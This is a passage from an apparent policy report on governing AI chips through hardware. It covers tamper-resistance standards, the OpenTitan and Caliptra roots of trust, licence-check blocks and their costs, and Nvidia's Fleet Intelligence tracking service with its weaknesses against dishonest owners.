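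For tamper resistance, the nearest existing standard is FIPS 140-3. Its four levels run from level 1, which requires no special protection against someone opening the device, to level 4, which requires the device to detect a break-in from any direction and erase its keys. A rule could cite one of these levels for a small security processor, but it would still need a new test for an enclosure that has to release a kilowatt of heat. The levels also do not specify how much money or time an attack should take.

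The parties also have to agree on who decides that a chip has passed. For Caliptra, an open security design that several companies share, outside reviewers audit the circuit code and firmware, and independent firms check parts of the design mathematically. Anyone can copy and alter the code, but the founding companies decide who may use the Caliptra trademark. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes the design as "FIPS 140-3 Ready" and its first version as capable of level 1, but a company that builds Caliptra into a chip would still have to have its own product certified.

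### Two open roots of trust

OpenTitan is a complete security chip with published source code. Google started the project in 2018 with partners including lowRISC, the non-profit that now maintains it. The first version, Earl Grey, is a separate chip that checks a computer's startup software, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton manufactures it. Google reported in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale and that it expected to deploy OpenTitan in its own data centres later that year. More than 275 people have contributed code. The project runs over 40,000 tests each night, which exercise more than 90 percent of the design.

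Caliptra is a block of circuitry that companies build into larger chips, such as GPUs and server processors. It gives the chip an identity, measures its startup software and signs reports. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project. Version 1.0 followed in February 2024. Version 2.1, announced in October 2025, added protection for encrypted storage and stronger defences against future quantum computers (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). According to lowRISC, parts of OpenTitan are being incorporated into Caliptra.

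The Caliptra block is small. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, gives 1,640,145 logic gates for the full version. Ansari gives about 40,000 transistors for 9,000 gates in a different security circuit. At that ratio, Caliptra's logic would need around 7 million transistors, less than 0.01% of the 80 billion in an H100. The size matters for inspection as well as cost, because an inspector who only has to examine the security block has far less to scan.

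It is unclear how many AI chips contain Caliptra. In *Caliptra*, an early newsletter article, SemiAnalysis expected every data-centre chip from the four founders to include it. Bryankel reports broad adoption but names no AI accelerator. Nvidia's GPUs have relied on a processor that handles security along with other jobs. The security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed generally preferred a region of the chip dedicated to security, which Caliptra could provide.

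Both designs can identify a chip and show what software it started with, but they don't count operations, check licences or establish where the chip is, so neither is a governance mechanism. Petrie and colleagues recommend both as starting points for a guarantee processor, which would also need the missing functions.

### What a mandate could skip

In the illustrative timetable above, the standard accounts for only six months out of eight years, but a standard can save more than this when many parties are involved. Suppose five chip designers each have to satisfy six governments. If each designer works out separate messages and tests with each government, they have to negotiate 30 arrangements. With a common standard, each of the 11 parties adapts its systems once.

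A standard also makes the law quicker to write. Without one to cite, officials must define tamper evidence themselves, find laboratories that can test for it and settle disputes about the results. Most of that work starts only after legislators have acted.

An open design can remove engineering work as well. The milestones that OpenTitan has published show how much:

| Date | Milestone | Months since public launch |
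|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Public launch | 0 |
| June 2023 | Circuit code frozen | 43 |
| November 2023 | Tape-out | 48 |
| February 2024 | Working chips validated | 51 |
| February 2025 | Production begins | 63 |
| March 2026 | Chromebooks ship with the chip | 76 |

A company that starts from OpenTitan's code can avoid much of the first 43 months. It would still need roughly the remaining 33, although a company adding the block to a chip it was already planning could do most of this work on its normal schedule. OpenTitan also has a version called Darjeeling for use inside larger chips. The chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had produced and set up a security processor that uses Darjeeling.

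OpenTitan took 76 months, longer than the 18 months to four years that CNAS estimates for developing secure mechanisms in AI chips, even though it only had to serve as a root of trust in a chip that produces little heat. But it was the first project of its kind and had no government deadline. The lower CNAS figures are therefore easier to believe if chipmakers reuse existing security designs, whether open or their own.

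### From source code to the chip in hand

Publishing a chip's source code lets anyone examine what its designers intended. But the chip a buyer receives is several steps removed from that code, and a state that suspects the manufacturer would want to check each step.

| Step | What a suspicious state can check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read it, run the tests and prove small parts correct | A weakness that looks like an ordinary design choice |
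| List of logic gates | Compare it with the code, using its own software | A fault in the software that does the comparing |
| Physical layout | Work back from the layout to the circuit | Tiny additions that exploit electrical effects |
| Finished chip | Strip and photograph a random sample | Altered chips outside the sample |
| Delivered device | Check seals, serial numbers and shipping records | A swap between the factory and the data centre |
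| Running firmware | Compare its signed fingerprint with the expected one | Startup code that reports a false fingerprint |

Checking the source code is the easiest step, provided there isn't much of it. Engineers can prove that a small program or circuit meets its specification, but this becomes slow and expensive as the design grows. Baker and colleagues contrast Linux with open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years, while some of the hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. A system that only had to verify compliance with AI rules could leave out most of what an ordinary operating system does.

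Software then converts the code into logic gates and arranges them on the silicon. A state can repeat part of this work or compare the results independently, but it needs the layout to do so. Foundries usually treat their manufacturing details as trade secrets, so a project that publishes all its circuit code may still be unable to publish everything the factory received.

The link between the published design and the finished chip is the weakest. If a factory added a circuit, the published code would not change. Comparing images of a stripped chip with the published design is still an unsolved problem. Taking a chip apart also destroys it, so any assurance about the chips that go into the data centre is statistical.

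Attestation does not close this gap, because the chip's startup code measures the firmware, including itself, so altered startup code can report the fingerprint of an unaltered version. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a sample of chips and scanning the small memory that holds their first startup instructions. The designer also normally supplies the expected fingerprint. If neither side trusts the designer, the two sides could produce the fingerprint together by simulating a correct startup on hardware that both accept.

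All of this still requires open code, because without it an inspector could photograph every transistor in a chip and have no agreed design to compare the pictures with.

### How rivals could come to trust one device

Aarne and Petrie think an international body would probably begin with an interim standard that draws on existing technology, then work on a permanent one. They describe several ways to do this.

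The quickest option is to review a design that already exists. Anyone can study Caliptra's code, attend meetings and contribute after signing a licence agreement. But its technical decisions need a three-quarters vote of a committee made up of the four American founders, so a Chinese reviewer could recommend a change but not vote for it. Review may also miss weaknesses that someone planted deliberately. Aarne and Petrie recall the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Reviewers who ask the designers to justify every choice are more likely to find such weaknesses than reviewers who only look for errors.

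States could also design the device together from the start. Each side would explain its choices as it proposed them, and the other could reject any that had no good explanation. This takes longer, and Aarne and Petrie think it is most worthwhile for the sealed enclosure. They expect that existing circuit designs and software would need less change, because experts can check logic after the fact much more thoroughly than they can check a physical barrier.

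If the two sides cannot work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor for the same device. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had a matching one. Each side could also supply an enclosure, with one nested inside the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they believed the two would not collude.

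The duplicate would raise the cost, for example from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. Aarne and Petrie don't regard this as fatal, but 10 percent is twice what they guess elsewhere that developers would accept to satisfy a regulation. Locking on a mismatch protects against secret manipulation, but it also lets either side shut down the other's data centres by making its own processor give wrong answers. That risk is harder to price, and a workable version would probably need a way to replace a suspect processor quickly under joint supervision.

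Another option is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other's chips, so that each would want the enclosures it makes to be as hard to open as possible. Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in its licence check could let the maker restrict the other bloc's chips.

Whatever design they choose, the parties would have to supervise production. Aarne and Petrie would place inspectors from each bloc in the factories and lock the machines so that they could not make a different design without the inspectors' approval. A separate organisation would test the chips, which would be assigned to laboratories at random. Customers would also receive randomly selected chips, so that an attacker who had corrupted a batch could not arrange to buy it. These measures add to the one-in-a-thousand sample for close examination. They are easier to apply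 to a small guarantee processor than to the AI chip beside it, which may come from another factory on a much tighter schedule.

### Publishing the design or keeping it secret

Attackers can read published code too. OpenTitan's partners also publish a catalogue of attack tests, and anyone can buy a Chromebook and practise on the chip inside. An attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to report it, and if the flaw is in the circuits, nobody can repair the chips already sold.

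Experience with closed designs suggests that secrecy often means fewer people look for flaws. Hardware security researchers told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Intel said it had found 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, all internally. Nvidia said it had no programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and companies with such programmes rarely offer more than $100,000, even for the most serious flaws. A working attack on a large share of the world's AI chips would be worth far more than that to a government.

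The best test of the open approach so far comes from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how engineers opened OpenTitan chips with acid and fine milling, disturbed them with lasers and electromagnetic pulses, and measured the signals they gave off while handling keys. The engineers assumed an attacker with strong equipment and physical access. The institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several hardening measures for future tape-outs. Changes to the circuits can benefit the next generation of chips but not those already in Chromebooks.

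The institute's laboratory is certified to the highest level of a leading security standard, but the certificate covers the site, not the chip. Google and lowRISC also took part in the tests, which made them less independent than an attack by a hostile team. The summary does not give the time needed to extract a key. The tests' main strength is that other laboratories can repeat the measurements with the same published tools, which a secret evaluation would not allow.

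The case for secrecy is weaker between rival states than between a company and ordinary thieves. A treaty partner won't accept a device it can't examine, so the most capable potential attacker will see the design anyway. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, so companies would lose less by disclosing the relevant parts. The keys must stay secret. There is also a reasonable argument for withholding the exact positions of an enclosure's sensors from the public, as long as both sides' inspectors know them, because publishing them might save an attacker months.

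### The cost of agreeing early

Committee work costs little. If 20 specialists each spend a fifth of their time on a standard for three years, that takes 12 person-years, or $3 million at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier for engineers. With a 15 percent chance of a mandate and a value of $500 million for each year saved, the standard would pay for itself if it brought the rule into effect about two weeks sooner. If a year is worth only $50 million, the standard would need to save nearly five months.

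Specialists are harder to find than money, because the people who could write a good standard are often the ones working on the next chip's security. An open design takes far more of their time than a specification does; OpenTitan, for example, took seven years.

The larger risk is agreeing on a poor design. If a committee sets the requirements for an enclosure before anyone has seriously attacked one, chipmakers will build to the required level and have little reason to go further. The standard also becomes harder to correct once a law cites it. Some design choices are built into the silicon and can't be changed later. Ansari points out that when a chip has its cryptography built into the hardware and experts later abandon that method, the owner has to replace the chip. A frozen design can also age quickly. The OpenTitan team froze its circuit code in June 2023, and by the time the first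 products shipped, it had already begun a second generation with newer defences against quantum computers.

The usual reply is to number the versions and expect to replace them. Caliptra went from version 1.0 to 2.1 in about 20 months, and a rule could require the current version for new chips. This works well for specifications and firmware, but less well for chips already sold, because a chip built to version 1 keeps its version 1 circuits. If a new version came out every year and chips ran for five years, a verifier would have to assess five versions at once and decide when the oldest was no longer adequate. Owners would resist that decision if it made expensive chips worthless.

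How long to wait before setting a standard depends on the subject. Mistakes in a message format are easy to correct in software, so there is little reason to delay. Requirements for enclosures are better left until skilled attackers have tested several prototypes. Rules on who may sign firmware fall in between, because changing them later may be easy technically but very difficult politically.

### What standards bodies have begun

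No standards body appears to have opened work specifically on chip governance by late 2026. The closest efforts are two drafts that individual contributors wrote for the IETF's attestation group. The group had not adopted either draft as of their latest versions, in June and September. An IETF draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

Richardson's country codes are one of these. His draft is at an early stage. It has a placeholder for further use cases and assigns the same number to the fields for a hallway and a room. It also builds on a general format for attestation results that was still a draft in May 2026.

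The other, *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), comes from engineers at JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefónica, Oracle and two further organisations. It would bind a server's location and the state of its software into one signed statement. If the two were separate, an intact server could run in the wrong country, or a compromised server could claim to be in the right one. The owner could prove that the server was inside an approved area without revealing its exact position. The profile would also fill a gap identified in IETF's *Zero-Trust Sovereign AI*, a presentation to the same group, which found that the existing token cannot express a boundary.

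Krishnan and colleagues are writing for banks and governments that want assurance that their data stays in an approved place. Operators of such servers usually want to pass the check honestly, whereas a smuggler wants to deceive it. The signature would show only that nobody altered the location reading after the sensor produced it, so an owner who fed the sensor a false satellite signal could still get a valid signature. The draft allows for other sources, including timed replies, so a location check of the kind tested on the H100 could supply the reading. Krishnan and colleagues also leave open who would keep the official map used to turn a position into a legal jurisdiction, which could cause disputes where borders are contested.

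The industry groups behind Caliptra are working on related problems. The nine sessions that CHIPS Alliance listed for the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit covered identities, encryption keys, testing and updates, but none covered location checks, meters or licences. CNAS (2024) urged NIST, the US standards agency, to develop security standards for AI hardware with the engineering body IEEE and the international standards organisation ISO. Such standards would strengthen the root of trust that every mechanism needs, but they would not specify the mechanisms themselves. If Congress requires location checks before any of these bodies takes up the subject, the Commerce Department will probably have to write the technical requirements itself.

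## Designs ready for manufacture

A chipmaker with a tested prototype and an agreed standard would still have to fit the mechanism into a real chip. Someone could finish that work in advance and stop just before tape-out. This would cut 3.5 years from the illustrative eight-year timetable for tamper-proof chips. But a finished design fits only one chip and one factory process, and both change every year or two.

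### What has to be finished before tape-out

Chip companies build new chips largely from ready-made circuit blocks, some of which they license from other firms. A governance feature could be one more block. To be ready for tape-out, it would need:

- code describing the circuit, which engineers have simulated and, for the most sensitive parts, proved correct
- a physical layout for the factory process that will print it
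- tests showing that the block works with the rest of the chip and doesn't slow it down
- firmware that carries messages between the block and the outside world
- a plan for keys, covering who creates them, how they get into the chip and who can replace them

Factories name their processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer and denser ones. Engineers can reuse a design's code when moving from a 5 nm process to a 3 nm one, but they have to redo the layout. Petrie and Aarne would also manufacture and test samples of their guarantee processor before treating it as ready for real use.

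### Thousands of licence checks on one chip

James Petrie's proposal in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* shows what such a feature might look like inside an AI chip. He would scatter thousands of small security blocks among the ordinary circuits. Each would control something minor but essential, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right. A block would work like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random number.
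2. A small processor on the chip collects these numbers from all the blocks and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops the circuit it controls.

The chip stops by default, unless its licence is renewed, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline. An old licence can't be reused because the random number changes with each renewal. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed their licences twice a day for five years, the authoriser would sign about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new 128-bit number matched any of the earlier ones would be about 1 in 10^25.

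Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have built one with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000, which gives the area of the whole system:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5 percent

The security comes from the number of blocks. If an attacker could bypass one block without damaging the circuit beside it 999 times out of 1,000, the chance of bypassing all 10,000 blocks without damage would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. That budget allows $100,000 per chip, over three times the price of an H100, so the project could afford an expensive bypass on each one.

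This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. Ten thousand copies of one circuit would share any flaw in its design, and a mathematical weakness in the signature method would compromise them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types, including some that use quantum-resistant signatures and some that use no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits shared with the authoriser. Engineers would have to verify and lay out each type separately.

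### Why a small area can still be expensive

The silicon itself costs very little. *CATCH* (2025), a tool for estimating chip costs, puts a square millimetre at $0.25 on a 5 nm process. At that price, 0.5 percent of the area of an 800-square-millimetre chip, about the size of the largest AI chips, would cost $1.

Design work costs more. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, estimate the one-off cost of a chip with a formula:

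one-off cost = (chip-wide work per mm² × chip area) + (block design per mm² × block area, summed over the blocks) + fixed costs such as masks

The chip-wide work includes checking the whole system and arranging it on the silicon. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) estimates the total one-off cost of a 7 nm AI accelerator at about $35 million, including masks, software tools, licences, packaging, server design and labour. If that entire cost grew in proportion to chip area, the security blocks would add only $175,000.

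That is probably far too low, because the formula treats every square millimetre as equally difficult. The blocks would affect the whole chip. Auditors would have to confirm that every path for data or calculation passes through several of them, or an attacker could write software that uses only the unguarded paths. Designers would also have to find 10,000 places where a signal could take an extra step without slowing the chip. Petrie accepts that the blocks could complicate the physical design.

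Ansari questions whether such small blocks could also resist physical attack. The answer depends partly on their type. Blocks that check public-key signatures hold no secret, so measuring their power use would not help an attacker forge a licence. Blocks with shared secret keys would need protection against such measurements. Every type would need some defence against voltage or laser pulses that make a failed check pass. Petrie suggests pulse detectors, duplicate counters and checks at random moments, which would add to the 40,000 transistors. Even at double the size, the blocks would take up only 1 percent of the chip, so the more important uncertainty is whether the defences work.

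Some blocks will also be faulty. *CATCH* assumes 0.005 defects per square millimetre for a 3 nm process. At that rate, blocks covering 4 square millimetres would contain a defect in about 1 chip in 50. If the faulty block guarded a single computing unit, the maker could switch off that unit and sell the chip, but if it guarded a path that the whole chip shares, the maker might have to discard the chip.

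Delay is a bigger financial risk. If a chipmaker sells a million chips a year at $30,000 each, a one-month delay postpones $2.5 billion of sales. A 1 percent chance of that delay postpones an expected $25 million of sales by a month, while the blocks' silicon costs $1 million across all million chips. A flaw that blocked legitimate use after tape-out would be worse, because the repair could require new masks. Petrie thinks that the methods chipmakers already use to test other blocks would reduce this risk. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, but those methods are less effective at finding faults that an attacker deliberately provokes.

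The keys make it hard to finish the design before a mandate exists. Petrie would build the authoriser's public key into the circuit so that nobody could write in a wrong one later. The masks would then contain the key, so the authoriser would have to exist before tape-out. He also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, which would require changing at least one mask per batch. Writing the keys in after manufacture would solve both problems, but someone could then write in a wrong one. A government could finish almost everything else in advance, but it would still have to decide who signs the licences.

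### Inside the chip, in firmware or on the board

Ansari compares three ways to build a licence check or a meter: spreading blocks through the AI chip, adapting the performance counters that chips already have, and putting a separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure.

| | Blocks inside the AI chip | Existing performance counters | Separate processor on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| New manufacturing | Part of the AI chip's own tape-out | None if firmware sets the limits | A smaller chip, which can use an older process |
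| Tied to one chip generation | Strongly | Partly, because firmware changes | Less, because board connections change more slowly |
| Help needed from the chipmaker | At every step | Signing the firmware | Mostly access to data |
| Chips already sold | Cannot be added | Can be added | Can sometimes be added |
| Main weakness | No single protected boundary, and hard to audit | Anyone who controls the firmware can change the readings | The owner may disconnect it or feed it false data |

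The counters are the cheapest design to start with. RAND researchers cited by Ansari suggest adding logic that stops the chip when a counter reaches a limit set by the chip's licence. A simpler version would need only firmware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) thinks existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they have the firmware protections described earlier and can store data securely when the power is off. Public documentation suggests that the H100 meets both conditions. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors where a rule needs stronger assurance.

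One option for a separate processor is to replace the plug-in module that manages many servers and handles some of their security with a governance version. This module can already read the board's power use, but it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. Nvidia's 72-chip rack uses the standard electrical connection for this module but a board 10 percent smaller, so a module built to the standard would not fit without changes.

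The processor could also be a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA), which engineers configure after manufacture. This would avoid a tape-out. Petrie and Aarne add that an FPGA's regular structure might make physical tampering easier to spot.

If the processor is inside the AI chip, the same masks print both, so nobody can divert the chip before the processor is fitted, as they could with an add-on. Signals that stay inside the chip are also harder to alter. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining the governance circuits to one dedicated region, which the chipmaker could publish without revealing the rest of its design. That would make audits easier but lose the protection of thousands of scattered blocks.

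Engineers could also put the guarantee processor on a chiplet, a small chip that shares a package with the AI chip. The chiplet could use an older process, but it would need circuits to communicate with the AI chip. Feng and Ma assume these circuits take up 10 percent of each chiplet and treat the circuits for each process as a separate design. A chiplet would therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the work of moving to a new process.

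### What design, masks and test runs cost

The cheapest way to get a real sample is to share a wafer with other customers. The *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives a price of nearly $100,000 for a 2 mm by 2 mm chip, the smallest some services accept, on processes of about 16 nm and below. Even at a tenth of the H100's transistor density, that sample could hold about 1,000 of Petrie's blocks. A foundation could therefore give an attack laboratory a real block to break for about $100,000 plus the engineers' time.

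Production requires a full set of masks. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a chip that runs language models, estimates that a 28 nm set costs roughly $2 million to $3 million. At $2.5 million, the masks would add $250 to each chip in a run of 10,000 and $2.50 in a run of a million. The paper also gives a cost of $4,500 for a 28 nm wafer, or about 6 cents per square millimetre. At that rate, the silicon in a 25 square millimetre security chip would cost about $1.60 before packaging and testing.

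No engineering or official source appears to give a comparable mask price for 5 nm or 3 nm, the processes closest to those of today's leading AI chips. Market estimates rarely explain what they include. The missing price matters less than it seems, because a chipmaker has to buy masks for its AI chip anyway. Blocks inside that chip would add to mask costs only if they caused a second tape-out.

For a separate chip, engineers' time costs more than masks. Petrie and Aarne budget 10 to 40 person-years for designing an open guarantee processor block, or $2.5 million to $10 million at $250,000 a person-year. With one test run and a set of 28 nm masks, the total would be about $5 million to $13 million, excluding the enclosure and the security tests. Stopping just before the masks would save at most $3 million of that. A processor that rechecked the AI chip's arithmetic would probably need a newer,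 more expensive manufacturing process.

### How a finished design goes out of date

Each new AI chip can change the manufacturing process, the layout and the speed of its connections, so a security block that worked in the last chip has to go through system checks and physical design again. Feng and Ma describe these steps as a large part of one-off cost. Reusing a whole chiplet, rather than just the block, avoids most of them.

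Speed is a particular problem for a guarantee processor on the main data path, which has to keep up with each generation's connections. Petrie and Aarne expect a device that only takes measurements to need less frequent changes. Companies also connect their chips in different ways, so *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls for mechanisms that can adapt to many kinds of cluster.

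The cost of keeping a design current depends on how much work each new chip repeats:

upkeep = design cost × share of work repeated × number of chipmakers × number of generations

Suppose the original design took 25 person-years, or $6.25 million. Four chipmakers each release a new generation every 18 months, which means 16 adaptations over six years. No published source gives the share of work repeated, so the shares in this table are assumptions:

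| Route | Work repeated for each new chip | Cost per adaptation | Cost over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks inside the AI chip | 30% | $1.9 million | $30 million |
| Separate processor on the board | 10% | $0.6 million | $10 million |
| Existing counters | One person-year of firmware work | $0.25 million | $4 million |

For blocks inside the chip, upkeep would cost almost five times as much as the original design. If each adaptation repeated 60 percent of the work, the bill would be $60 million.

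The spending could still be worthwhile. Moving from an agreed standard to a finished design saves 18 months in the illustrative timetable. With a 15 percent chance of a mandate, spending $36 million breaks even if each year sooner that the rule takes effect is worth about $160 million. That is less than the $500 million assumed earlier, but the calculation leaves out delays to the chipmakers' products and assumes that all four companies take part.

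Stopping at this stage is also awkward for blocks inside an AI chip. Once engineers have placed and tested the blocks in a particular chip, removing them before tape-out means redoing part of the layout. By then, a chipmaker would probably find it easier to manufacture the blocks and leave them switched off. Anyone who doesn't want unused controls in shipped chips would do better to stop earlier, with tested code and a few sample chips. A separate processor avoids this problem because its finished design can be stored without affecting the AI chip.

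### Who could hold a finished design

Only the chipmaker can finish a design that goes inside its own chip, because nobody else has the full layout. Its main incentive to do so may be access to markets. Petrie suggests that firmware licensing could let companies sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. In its December 2024 paper, CNAS similarly recommended that the Commerce Department define security features that would exempt chips from new restrictions.

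A government could own the design of a separate processor and license it to every chipmaker. This would prevent one company from controlling a part its rivals had to use, but foreign buyers might trust the part less. CNAS named several possible US funders and coordinators, including the defence research agency DARPA and the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private body that Congress funded in 2022. A consortium like the one behind Caliptra could share the upkeep and let its members check one another's work, though they would have to agree on who would pay when only one member changed its chips.

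Governments have supported chip prototyping in general. *Revitalizing the U.S. Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2022), by the US president's science advisory council (PCAST), recommended a fund of about $500 million to help start-ups with money, prototyping and design tools. It also proposed a shared platform to which small companies and universities could attach their own chiplets. Nvidia's chief scientist and AMD's chief executive led the working group. Such a platform would be a good place to test a guarantee processor, but PCAST did not propose it for that purpose.

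No funder or government appears to have paid for a chip governance block that is ready for manufacture. ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, commissioned the three FlexHEG papers, but these are design studies. In the overview paper, Petrie and colleagues urged that work on "production-ready" devices begin as soon as possible. A chipmaker may have an unannounced finished block, and a government may have secretly paid for one.

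## Features already running on shipped chips

One check that export-control officials could use already runs on chips in customers' data centres, although no chipmaker has announced a governance block that is ready for manufacture. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a software service, reports which Nvidia chips an owner has, their condition and their location. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional tool, without any law requiring it, and a year later said it would make it compulsory for one group of foreign customers.

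### Two earlier cases

Google was probably the first company to track AI chips on a large scale. In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cited two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, who said the company already tracked the location of its own AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security purposes. Google did not comment. If the report is accurate, at least one large company finds tracking worthwhile when nobody requires it. It is little evidence of how well tracking would work against smugglers, though, because Google owns both the chips and the buildings and has no reason to evade its own tracking.

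From 2021, Nvidia also sold some gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, but miners gradually defeated the limit. Fleet Intelligence doesn't limit what owners can do with their chips, so honest owners have no similar reason to attack it.

### From private demonstration to general release

Nvidia privately demonstrated a location feature for some months before the press reported it. TRT World described it in December 2025 as an optional software update. An Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its messages to servers that Nvidia runs, using the confidential-computing functions in Nvidia's recent chips. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell chips first and was looking for ways to include the older Hopper and Ampere generations (which include the H100 and A100, respectively). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking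 for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* credits the original story to Reuters.

In its own announcement that month, Nvidia presented a maintenance service that would help data-centre operators spot overheating, failing parts and inconsistent settings. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it could read data from a chip but not change how the chip worked. Nvidia also said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. According to Infobae, the company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but declined to say whether it would help against smuggling.

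Nvidia could move quickly because much of the software already existed. The agent, the program that customers install on each server, builds on GPUd, an open-source monitoring program, and on Nvidia's existing tool for managing data-centre GPUs. Nvidia (2026) had published a version of the agent's code by 3 March. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN tried the service early, and in May Nvidia opened it free of charge to all owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. Nvidia (2026) says the agent uses less than 1 percent of the processor's time.

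### What an inspector could learn from it

The service is strongest at verifying a chip's identity. A separate Nvidia server checks each chip's attestation daily, or whenever the operator asks, and returns a pass or a fail.

Only Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, support this check. Hopper chips can join the service, but only for monitoring. The service probably causes this limit, not the chip, because the prototype location checks showed that the H100, a Hopper chip, can sign messages.

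The evidence for location is much weaker, because the recorded location is a label that the operator chooses. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, operators sort their machines into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries. Nvidia's *Inventory* describes a newer version, in which the operator sets the zone through the agent and the dashboard lists a machine without one as "Unassigned".

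A signed statement proves that a chip is genuine, but not where it is. If an operator moved a Blackwell server from Malaysia to China, kept it online and left the label unchanged, the daily integrity check would still pass. Timing the chip's replies, as in the private demonstrations, could expose the move if the time limit were strict enough. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it would verify location in an audit.

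The owner can also stop the reports. Nvidia's *Usage* lists a single command that removes a machine's credentials and stops it from sending data until someone enrols it again. Machines without a network connection can save their readings to a spreadsheet file, which the owner could edit before sharing it.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | What a dishonest owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware of newer chips | A statement that the chip signs and Nvidia checks | Little, without extracting the key |
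| Compute zone | A label the owner sets | Enter a false one |
| Activity and power use | A program on the owner's server | Alter the program or its readings |
| Continued presence | Reports from enrolled machines | Stop reporting and blame a fault |

These choices make sense for a maintenance tool, because an operator gains nothing by falsifying its own dashboard, but they become weaknesses when an export-control officer relies on the same data.

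### From an option to a condition of business

Nvidia began to require the tool for some computing providers in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so Nvidia could press providers to take part without legal power. The tool remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

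On 30 November Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. Nvidia said the tool lets these customers verify the identity and location of their products during BIS audits, and that it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It announced the requirement under the heading "Technology to Combat Smuggling and Diversion", though a year earlier it would not say whether the software could help against smuggling. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the announcement came just before Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was due to answer questions in Congress about how the company's chips had reached China.

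TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia gave no enforcement procedures or penalties for customers who fail to comply. TecnoAndroid adds that it gave no start date. The scope is also unclear. Nvidia refers to non-US providers, while The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* refers to AI cloud providers outside the US. An American company with a data centre in Malaysia might fit only one of these descriptions.

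An operator can leave the service with one command, so the requirement is only as strong as the response when a machine stops reporting. Nvidia could threaten to stop selling the operator chips, which would deter a growing cloud company that needs the next generation, but not a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear.

The rule would also miss buyers who are not cloud companies. An investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, found that restricted chips had reached China through shell companies and purchases for research projects, according to Tom's Hardware. Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip, because a Chinese company can rent time on a server that never leaves Singapore. The US Commerce Department's new rules on remote access address that problem separately, and Nvidia said it would apply them worldwide.

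Buyers may also accept the tool because it could help them get export approval. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the sales chief of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, complains that the latest US export rules already add a new layer of compliance for honest customers. But he says his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped win approval for a sale. If export licences came to depend on the tool, the government could penalise buyers who didn't use it by refusing their next licence, which Nvidia cannot do.

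### How much of the installed base it reaches

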